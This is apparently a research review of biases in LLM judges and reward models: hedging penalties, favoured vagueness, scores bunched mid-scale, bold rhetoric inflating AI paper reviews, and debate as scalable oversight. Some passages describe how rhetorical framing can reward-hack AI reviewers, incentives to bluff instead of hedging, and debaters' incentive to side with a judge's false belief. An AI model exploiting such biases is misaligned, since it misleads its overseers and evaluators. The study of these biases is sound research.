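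When both answers were correct, the judge should have declared a tie but almost never did, although it declared ties in 89 per cent of the pairs in which both answers were wrong. A plainly worded wrong answer beat a hedged right one in only two of 1,280 comparisons.

This result comes from one judge, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The questions were short and factual, and the judge always had the reference answer. Datta and Baitalik suggest that this setting favours concise answers that look like the reference, and they don't claim a general bias against hedging.

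Datta and Baitalik's findings conflict with EMBER's less than they seem to. They used mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably", and their questions were so easy to mark that the judge was right 99.8 per cent of the time. That left few doubtful cases in which a hedge could change the verdict. In EMBER, GPT-4o rejected 7 per cent of the correct replies even when they were plainly worded. Hedges may therefore matter more when the judge is unsure of its verdict. The pilot also shows that small tests of this kind can mislead, because the effect of a clumsy sentence can look like a bias against uncertainty.

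### Reward models penalise hedges on right and wrong answers alike

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Four of the models were recent, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The fifth was older and based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each answer, the researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

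They first set out how an unbiased reward model that can do the task should rank four kinds of answer. From best to worst, these are plain correct, hedged correct, hedged incorrect and plain incorrect. A hedge should therefore lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

The Brier score gives the same order. If we read the plain version as 95 per cent confidence and the hedged version as 70 per cent, the penalties are 0.0025 for plain and right, 0.09 for hedged and right, 0.49 for hedged and wrong, and about 0.90 for plain and wrong. A writer who is right on 70 per cent of such questions expects a penalty of 0.21 from hedging and 0.27 from plain wording, and so does better by hedging honestly.

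The actual reward models gave hedged answers lower scores in both cases. On the mathematics questions, the leaderboard's top model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer in plain wording only 0.7 per cent of the time. It scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time. If hedging lowers the score whether the answer is right or wrong, a model scores best by never hedging, however unsure it is.

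The five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. The DeBERTa model lost 9.4 points, and the recent models lost between 22.6 and 30.6. These losses are much larger than GPT-4o's 5 points in EMBER's pairs, even though the hedge was milder than many of EMBER's.

The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether a model had ranked the plain answers correctly. On the mathematics questions, each of the four recent models preferred the plain version of the correct answer at least 99 per cent of the time in both groups.

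### Removing one internal direction

Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias that takes little computation. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers took hundreds of answers, each in a hedged and a plain version, and calculated the difference between the average representations of the two versions. This difference is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to hedging.

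They then removed this direction from every answer before scoring it. If h is an answer's representation and p is the hedging direction, scaled to have length 1, the model scores

h − (p · h) p

instead of h. The term p · h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction. If hedging were the east–west direction on a map, the operation would erase every answer's east–west position and leave its north–south position unchanged. This doesn't require any retraining.

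After the correction, the penalty for hedging a correct answer lay between −3.6 and 1.8 points, where a negative figure means that the hedged answers did slightly better. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was unchanged at 70.1 per cent. Their preferences also became more sensible, in that overall they tended to prefer plain wording when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording when they had not.

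The researchers built the direction from the same phrase they used in the main test, so it is partly to be expected that the penalty nearly disappeared. There is some evidence that the correction works more widely. On RewardBench 2, it changed which of two responses a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, averaging 3.29 for the newly preferred responses and 2.40 for those they replaced.

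A second experiment shows that the method can also remove useful information. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers and built a separate set of directions for these labels. They then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and its ability to pick the right answer, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Removing the whole component along these directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing only half of the component left the second model's correlation at 0.35. Developers would therefore need to tune the correction for each reward model.

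### When a hedge deserves a lower mark

The penalties in the first part of EMBER are errors, because the judges had the reference answer and were asked only about correctness. Datta and Baitalik's judges also erred when they almost always preferred plain wording in pairs where both answers were correct, although choosing between two right answers does less harm than rejecting a right answer.

A judge without a reference answer has more reason to mark down hedging, since hedged answers were wrong more often in the data from *Wrong with Confidence*. Suppose such a judge must choose between a hedged answer and a plain one, exactly one of which is right. If the error rates from that study hold for these answers, the hedge multiplies the odds that the hedged answer is right by 0.38. A judge that cannot assess the answers at all should then choose the plain one, and will be right 73 per cent of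 the time. A judge that favours the hedged answer on content alone should switch to the plain one only if it is less than 73 per cent sure of its choice.

On this reasoning, weak judges should rely on hedges more than strong judges do, and the results for EMBER's pairs fit that pattern. Llama-3-8B had the lowest accuracy on plain pairs and lost the most when the right response was hedged, 30 points. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy and lost the least, 5 points. The researchers had added EMBER's hedges to right and wrong responses alike, so the hedges gave no clue to which response was right, but the judges could not know this. Part of the penalty in pairs may therefore be a reasonable habit applied in an artificial setting. The same defence is weaker for reward models, which also work without a reference. A sensible judge should react less to a hedge on a question it can answer, but the reward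 models reacted about the same on questions they could answer and questions they couldn't.

Developers may also want judges to mark down hedges for reasons other than correctness. For example, a user who asks for something dangerous should get a clear refusal. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric for safety questions that treated hedging in a refusal as a fault.

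A judge that penalises hedging can favour the less honest of two models. Two models might give identical answers to 100 questions, except that one hedges the 30 answers it is least sure of, of which 20 are right and ten are wrong. If a judge behaved as GPT-4o-mini did in Datta and Baitalik's test, the hedging model would lose practically all of the 20 comparisons in which its hedged answer was right. It would gain almost nothing from the ten in which it was wrong, because about nine would be ties and the other would probably go to the unhedged answer. The hedging model would therefore lose by about 20 to nil, despite being more honest about its uncertainty.

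### Judges from 2026

The LLM judges in these hedging experiments are old, and the reward models are mostly from 2025. Developers now have much stronger judges than any of these, so the size of the penalties may have changed.

The closest evidence on how current judges treat hedging comes from a test of emotional tone. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used tests from *Justice or Prejudice?*, in which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) catalogued twelve biases of LLM judges, including emotional tone but not hedging. In the tone test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of two correct answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the experimenters checked whether the judge changed its choice.

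Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts by the two older judges, beyond the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. For the 2026 judges, the figure was at most 6, but they reacted to emotional tone at least as strongly as the older judges did. Progress on one superficial bias therefore doesn't guarantee progress on another, and a penalty for hedging could also have survived. However, an angry or fearful rewrite may also make an answer less clear, in which case a lower rating would be partly deserved, while adding "I think" changes a sentence much less.

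Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. In most of the tests, an irrelevant cue changed 30 per cent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3 per cent of those above 0.9. A sensible judge would treat weak evidence in roughly this way. Emotional tone was one of the exceptions, because it overturned confident verdicts as well. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent.

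Judges also don't seem to object to every kind of qualification. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), assertiveness and qualification had almost equally strong positive associations with a judge's approval, and acknowledging limitations had a weaker positive one. These are only correlations, and a long, careful answer may well be both assertive and qualified. But they suggest that explaining where a claim stops holding affects a judge differently from opening with "I'm not sure".

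Wording also matters when somebody else comments on the answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added a reviewer's remark to the judge's instructions that always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it. Even hedged remarks swayed judges including Claude Opus 4.7, and firm remarks from a supposed expert swayed them more. This shows that recent judges still give firm wording more weight, but the experiment tested advice to the judge rather than the answer being judged, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 would mark down a hedged answer.

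### Does reasoning help?

Many current judges reason at length before giving a verdict, which might make them less swayed by wording. Jayarao and colleagues tested this on small Qwen 3 models, which can run with or without written reasoning. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, kept the same verdict despite misleading cues about 91 per cent of the time with reasoning and 85 per cent without. The cues included the order of the answers, claims about what most people prefer and padding, but not hedges. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models are still susceptible to judging biases but are more robust on factual content.

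Direct tests of wording had more mixed results, though they used older models that were merely told to reason. EMBER's researchers asked Llama-3-70B to write out its reasoning before judging. When it compared pairs of responses, this cut the loss from hedging the right one from 16.5 points to 7.7. But when it scored single replies against a reference, the loss on GPT-4's correct replies grew from 3.0 points to 13.6. A warning that such phrases "may be deceiving" helped slightly in the pairs and made the loss on single replies slightly worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* concludes that both methods improve robustness, but for correct answers they did so only in the pairs.

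How a judge reasons may matter more than whether it reasons at all. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges two summaries of a document with the same content, one rewritten in a more assertive tone. The five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from 2024 or earlier. When they gave a verdict directly, the assertive tone moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the rewritten summary. When they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency in turn, it moved 8 to 14 per cent. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give an assertive tone extra credit on criteria such as fluency, so they have more chances to reward it when they work through a list of criteria.

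A third procedure nearly removed the effect. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting passages to support them, without being allowed to give a verdict. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change. The assertive tone changed at most 2 per cent of the verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

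The freedom to declare a tie doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Judges that worked through the criteria without fixed notes also called 71 to 84 per cent of pairs of equivalent summaries a tie when nothing distinguished them, but they still reacted most strongly when one summary sounded more certain.

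## Experiments on content: how judges treat vague, balanced and middling answers

The effect of an answer's content on judges is harder to test than the effect of an added hedge, because changing what an answer claims usually changes other things too. The experiments suggest that judges favour vague answers, avoid the ends of rating scales, and give higher marks to research papers that present their work boldly. None of the experiments compares moderate claims with bold ones known to be right.

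### Vague answers

The main experiment on vagueness is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that language models tend to overdo: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 queries to build pairs of answers meant to differ only in that feature. For vagueness, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to be vaguer, and then rewrote the vague version to be specific again. The judges compared the two rewrites, so any oddities from rewriting should have affected both.

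The queries that tested vagueness were about research on language processing. One asked how researchers had studied how to generate clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed how newer models had changed the field and how researchers adapt them to ambiguous dialogue. The vague answer had a few words each on data, technology, evaluation, applications and "ongoing challenges". People preferred the specific answer, but the reward models chose the vague one.

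Across all the vagueness pairs, four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters chose the vague answer about 61 per cent of the time, more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did.

Three of the paper's authors made the human judgments here, because these queries needed specialist knowledge. Crowdworkers judged the other four features. The three authors agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did on any of those four, but they knew what the experiment was about, which may have made them harder on the vague answers.

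### Vagueness or breadth?

Bharadwaj and colleagues conjecture that vague statements escape penalties because they are harder to falsify. That would explain the result, but so would a simpler preference for breadth. GPT-4o was told to write the vague version as an overview that touched on "a wider range of related aspects", and to write the specific version by picking the most relevant aspect and going deeper. The judges were therefore often comparing many shallow points with one deep one, and someone who wanted a survey of the field might reasonably choose the shallow points. In the example above, the vague answer was also divided under labels, while the specific one was in ordinary paragraphs. That difference alone could have decided that comparison, since the models preferred the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time when structure was the feature under test.

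The training data also offer little support for the conjecture. If human raters had been lenient towards vague answers, such answers should be unusually common among the ones they preferred. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues point to imbalances for lists and jargon instead. When only one answer was a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. The correlation between vagueness and human preference was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, where people liked vagueness less than the models did.

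A better experiment would vary breadth and specificity separately. For the question about the benefits of exercise, it could compare one specific claim, several specific claims, one vague claim and several vague claims. A judge that favours breadth should rate several specific claims as highly as several vague ones. If falsifiability explains the preference for vagueness, that preference should be strongest when some of the specific claims are false or look doubtful to the judge. The experiment would also need to check the facts, because a judge that marks down a specific answer for a real mistake is judging correctly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports no check on whether GPT-4o's technical details were true.

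### Retraining on counterexamples

Further training reduced the reward models' preference for vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the models' original training data in which neither answer was vague, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the losing answer to make it vague. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, the models chose the vague answer about 30 percentage points less often. Their disagreement with people about vagueness fell by about 23 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9 to 36.

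The researchers did the same for the other features, and average disagreement across all five fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and for agreement with the user, but both rises could be due to chance.

GPT-4o produced the training examples using the same kind of instruction as for the test pairs, so the reward models may partly have learned to penalise broad overviews. More seriously, the vague answer loses in every added example, even though a vague answer is sometimes better, as "1879" is better than a wrong guess at the exact date of Einstein's birth. Such training could lead a reward model to encourage bluffing. Developers could guard against that by adding pairs in which a vague true answer beats a specific false one.

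### Scores that bunch together

A judge can also be cautious with its own scores by avoiding the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several models score 597 drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Human raters had scored each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), with about 100 drawings at each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that human raters had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet avoided the extremes even more.

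Some errors towards the middle of the scale are unavoidable, because a perfect drawing can only be scored too low. But 34.0 per cent of GPT-5's scores were too close to the middle, compared with 25.6 per cent for an image model trained on clock drawings.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 could recognise the extremes but avoided using them. This explanation fits the bottom of the scale better than the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but gave too few 0s. At the top, they cite as evidence the 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and got a 5. But GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5, which suggests that it couldn't tell the best drawings from the second best.

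With thirty scored examples in the prompt, GPT-5 awarded 52 per cent of deserved 5s, up from 22, but only 41 per cent of deserved 0s, up from 35. The researchers also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case these were making the model cautious, and the share of deserved 5s it awarded fell to 5 per cent. They suggest that models may have learned people's reluctance to give extreme ratings from training on human preferences, but they did not test this.

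Scores can also bunch away from the midpoint. One judge in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) was biased towards a score of 4. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from 1 to 10 and gave most of them a 6 or a 7. The papers it would have accepted on those ratings averaged 11.4 citations, compared with 8.6 for papers chosen at random and 19.4 for those that human reviewers accepted. When the same model compared papers in pairs and the researchers turned the results into a ranking, the papers it chose averaged 20.0 citations. The comparisons evidently drew out information about the papers that the ratings missed. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but pairwise judging looks like a good remedy for bunching.

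Part of the bunching in reviews comes from leniency. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 papers with human ones and found that it overrated the weaker papers but was closer to human reviewers on the stronger ones. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. Reviews written entirely by AI had compressed ratings and distinguished good papers from bad ones less well. Human reviewers who used a language model were less lenient.

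Bunching can favour either cautious or bold answers, depending on the score the cautious answer deserves. Suppose a writer can give a safe answer that certainly deserves 3 out of 5, or a bold one that will deserve either 5 or 0. If the judge scores accurately, the bold answer has the higher expected score when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the judge turns every 5 into a 4 and every 0 into a 1, the bold answer needs a chance above 67 per cent. But if the safe answer deserves only a 2, the same distortion lowers the required chance from 40 to 33 per cent. If the judge inflates only the low scores, the required chance always falls, because a failed bold answer loses fewer points.

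### Bold research under AI review

Research papers are a good place to look for a bias against boldness, since reviewers have to decide how much of a paper's claims to believe. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in full, making one aspect of its presentation bolder or more cautious. They were told to preserve the methods, results and limits of the evidence. Five AI reviewers then rated every version. Three aspects of presentation mattered most.

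| What the rewriting changed | Average change in rating, bolder version | Average change in rating, more cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope of the conclusions | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |

These changes are small on a scale that goes up to 10, but many papers are near the borderline. A paper was 12 percentage points more likely to get a 6 or higher, roughly a weak acceptance, when it presented its claims and novelty boldly rather than cautiously. Li and colleagues also tried a strict prompt that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation for its own sake. The prompt lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to the framing.

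If judges reward claims for being hard to refute, as the falsifiability conjecture holds, they should prefer a paper that limits its conclusion to the settings tested over one that generalises, because the narrower conclusion claims less. These reviewers preferred the broader version. This may be because a broad conclusion is worth more if it is true, since narrowing the scope mainly lowered their ratings of the paper's contribution.

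The experiment still can't show whether the reviewers favoured bold claims that were right, because the research was the same in every version and nobody established which papers' conclusions were true. Boldness helped papers whether human reviewers had rated them poorly or well. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) found that even unsupported praise raised an AI reviewer's scores when it was inserted into a paper's main sections.

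In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the wording of 504 ICLR papers, and had six AI reviewers score confident and hedged versions. The confident version got the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0 per cent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 per cent only in the hedged one. The hedged versions were unusually heavily hedged, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested, while removing emphatic words clearly changed the scores from only one. Newer models than those in the earlier experiments therefore still penalise hedging, at least when they review papers.

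The evidence on unusual content, unlike that on confident presentation, weakly suggests that AI judges disfavour it. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies finding that AI reviewers put technical soundness above novelty and may penalise innovative work. In *From Replication to Redesign*, the papers that ranked highest in GPT-4o mini's pairwise comparisons were on less novel topics than those that human reviewers chose. The researchers measured novelty by how far a paper's abstract was from the most similar abstract at the same conference. Some of the gap could come from a preference for certain fields, since the model accepted 12 per cent of papers on learning theory and 56 per cent of those on robotics, while human reviewers accepted 50 per cent and 32 per cent. A paper on an unusual topic may also make modest claims.

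Judges' answers are erratic when researchers ask them directly about novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated paper that human reviewers had praised as original. The other came from a paper that reviewers had called unoriginal, or from a single attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt mentioned that human reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Without that information, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the pairs with AI-generated ideas fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 per cent.

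Showing the judges related papers did little to help. In one case, a judge correctly called an idea novel, but after seeing separate papers on the two concepts that the idea combined, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Related papers also led a judge to call an unoriginal idea novel. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore give good reason to distrust such judges, but not to think they consistently undervalue new ideas.

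On the present evidence, an author who wanted to please AI reviewers would make strong claims about a familiar topic.

### When balance is the right answer

A balanced answer need not be vague, because it can explain two opposing views precisely. Whether it is a good answer depends on the question. People disagree about assisted dying largely because they hold different values, so a judge that rewards a fair account of both sides isn't penalising the truth. If the question is which planet is closest to Earth, "some say Venus and others say Mercury" accurately reports what people say but doesn't answer the question. When the evidence on a factual question is mixed, the right answer may be a probability near 50 per cent, but only if the evidence supports that figure.

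AI companies make much the same distinction in their guidance for models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. It also warns against false balance and says that Claude should state clear facts plainly, such as that the Earth is round. Claude may openly decline to answer but should generally avoid being deliberately vague. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks for fair descriptions of the main views without false balance. For factual questions, it ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

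Both companies have also used language models to grade political balance. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's policy. The grader checked whether the model had helped both sides equally well. This main measure does not reward moderate positions, since two forceful, one-sided essays could get full marks. A separate measure recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

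OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged. Its grader marked answers down for presenting political opinions as the model's own and for covering only one side, which encourages caution about taking positions. But it also marked them down for refusing to engage without good reason, so a model could not do well by avoiding the subject.

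Such grading needs explicit criteria, because a judge without them may not favour the middle. In *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reward models chose between answers that leaned towards opposite values, on questions such as whether family is important. When given no information about the user, the models strongly favoured secular values. Yet the researchers classified about 54 per cent of some 94,000 World Values Survey respondents as holding traditional values. None of the answers was balanced, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have preferred one that was.

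Judges may also favour answers that agree with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this, among other features, with questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The LLM judges chose the more agreeable answer in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 per cent. A judge with this preference would reward an extreme answer if the user held extreme views.

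### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have kept argument quality fixed, varied how extreme the conclusions were, and checked the judge's choices against a known truth. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how specific the answers were, and Li and colleagues varied how boldly authors presented the same work. The clock drawings had known scores, but they contained no claims for the models to assess.

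The simplest version would use evidence that supports one exact probability. Suppose a bag contains either 70 per cent red marbles and 30 per cent blue or the reverse, with equal probability, and someone draws marbles one at a time, putting each back. If they draw seven red and six blue, the probability that the bag is mostly red is 70 per cent. If they draw eight red and two blue, it is 99.4 per cent. In both cases the judge would choose between an answer of 70 per cent and an answer of 99 per cent, with arguments of the same length and structure. If it chose the right answer less often when that answer was 99 per cent, this would suggest a bias towards moderation.

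A strong judge would do the calculation itself, so the test would also need questions that the judge can't settle on its own. These could be about events that happened after its training data ended, as long as it saw only evidence from before they happened. The experimenters would have to count every bold claim, including those that turned out to be wrong. Readers who had not seen the conclusions could rate the arguments to check that they were equally good.

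The experimenters would also need to ask the judge for its opinion before it read any arguments, because only a penalty larger than that prior belief justifies would count as a bias. An experiment would need about 290 questions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent.

The judges' own explanations are not a reliable guide to why they chose an answer. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose a given answer by 30 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its explanations.

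## Debates decided by a judge

In those experiments, no opponent argued against the answers. In a debate, one side gains by exposing an answer's faults and the other by defending it. Debate could help a bold claim that is right, because a judge who would otherwise have dismissed it has to hear the case for it. It could also hurt such a claim, because a bold claim gives an opponent more to attack. Most of the evidence is about moderate positions, meaning answers close to what the judge already believed. A little is about vague claims, and none is about hedged wording.

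### How debate and consultancy work

Suppose the judge in the planet example believes the answer is Venus. The experimenters assign "Mercury" to one model and "Venus" to another. Each model reasons in private and then writes a speech for the judge. In a simultaneous debate, neither model sees the other's speech until the round is over. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can respond to the first in the same round. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Some experimenters also let the judge question the debaters between rounds.

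In consultancy, the experimenters assign a lone adviser an answer, "Mercury" or "Venus", which is wrong half the time. The adviser argues for it while the judge asks questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say this simulates a worst case in which the people giving feedback to a model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They add that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat, since a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time.

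In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a long text. The judge could see only the short quotations that the debaters chose. Human judges were up to 88 per cent accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with language models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. Otherwise it made little or no difference, except that it lowered accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters and there was no hidden article or image.

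### When the truth contradicts the judge

Two later experiments asked people for their opinion before the debate, so we can see what happened when they had initially rejected the true answer.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. The participants judged claims about the disease as true or false, before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, in which two copies of the model argued opposite sides, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies, in which a single copy argued for one side.

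*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three speeches of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent among the 92 people who judged a debate, and went from 51 to 49 per cent among the 80 who heard a single adviser.

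The percentages in the two papers imply the following counts.

| Experiment | Format | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Scientific developments | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Scientific developments | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

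Debate did better than consultancy because far fewer people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. It was no better at persuading people who started with the wrong answer to change their minds.

Advisers were better at persuading a judge of a surprising truth when they had no opponent. In the COVID-19 experiment, unopposed advisers who argued for a true answer that the judge had rejected succeeded 75 per cent of the time, but those who argued against a judge who was right also succeeded 51 per cent of the time. With an opponent, these rates fell to 45 and 15 per cent. The human judges therefore changed their minds less often in debates, but their changes were more often correct.

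Debaters still have an incentive to agree with the judge. When judges began with the false answer, the debater defending it won 55 per cent of the time. A debater who knew the judge's opinion and cared only about winning would have done slightly better by defending the false answer, although the difference could be due to chance. The incentive grows with the judge's confidence. Among people who began with the wrong answer, 62 per cent of those with confidence below 40 out of 100 changed to the right one after a debate, compared with 33 per cent of those above 70.

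The experiment on scientific developments comes close to testing bold truths against cautious falsehoods, though it wasn't designed to. In the examples listed, the true general belief is usually that scientists have achieved something, such as capturing an image of a black hole or confirming that planets orbit other stars. The false belief is that they haven't, or that it is impossible. Among people who held the false belief, the share choosing the right specific statement rose from 20 to 44 per cent after a debate. This is a large shift towards the bolder answer, but most still ended up wrong, and with only 45 people the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment would also have needed exciting claims that were false to show whether debate favoured the truth or just reports of success.

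Language models were less consistent judges. The researchers wrote a false general belief into some judges' instructions so that they would have something to unlearn. After debates, these judges' accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4 to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so some of their apparent stubbornness may have come from following instructions.

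Without an implanted belief, these models answered most questions correctly even before a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, which may be chance. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o scored 69.8 per cent as an ordinary judge, about the same as people. It scored up to 78.5 per cent when its instructions gave it the background and beliefs of a human participant, so an assigned belief does not always make a model a worse judge.

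### Fixed answers leave no room for retreat

All these debates assigned each side a fixed answer, so debaters couldn't hedge, which is the most natural way to please a cautious judge. A debater assigned "Mercury", for example, couldn't say that Mercury is often the closest planet or that the answer depends on what "closest" means. These debates can show that a judge rejects a bold claim, but not whether debaters would learn to stop making such claims.

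The experiment on scientific developments had a rule against retreating, which required every argument to follow the debater's assigned general stance. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on a shared position and express the same content in different words. This suggests that debaters may drift if free to do so, though the researchers feared drift towards agreement with each other, not towards the judge.

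Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments included two formats in which a model defends the answer it prefers instead of one assigned to it. In open debate, a second debater has to oppose that answer. In open consultancy, the model is the only adviser. To get results for these formats, they asked the debater model each question directly and then selected the existing transcripts in which its assigned answer matched the one it had given. The debater model's preferred answer was right on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of those without one, and 71 per cent of those with images.

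In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often. These two effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. If 84 answers in 100 are right, a one-point drop in the percentage of right answers accepted offsets a drop of about five points in the percentage of wrong answers accepted.

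In these results, having an opponent therefore puts a bold answer that is right at a slight disadvantage. But the results don't measure drift, because the model's "choice" was the answer it gave when nobody was judging a debate, and it had only two answers to choose from. A debater rewarded for winning might choose differently.

Elasky and colleagues gave the debaters more freedom. A proposer wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy for five pairs of models, using macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.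 With a simpler prompt, the gain for one of the three fell to 7 points.

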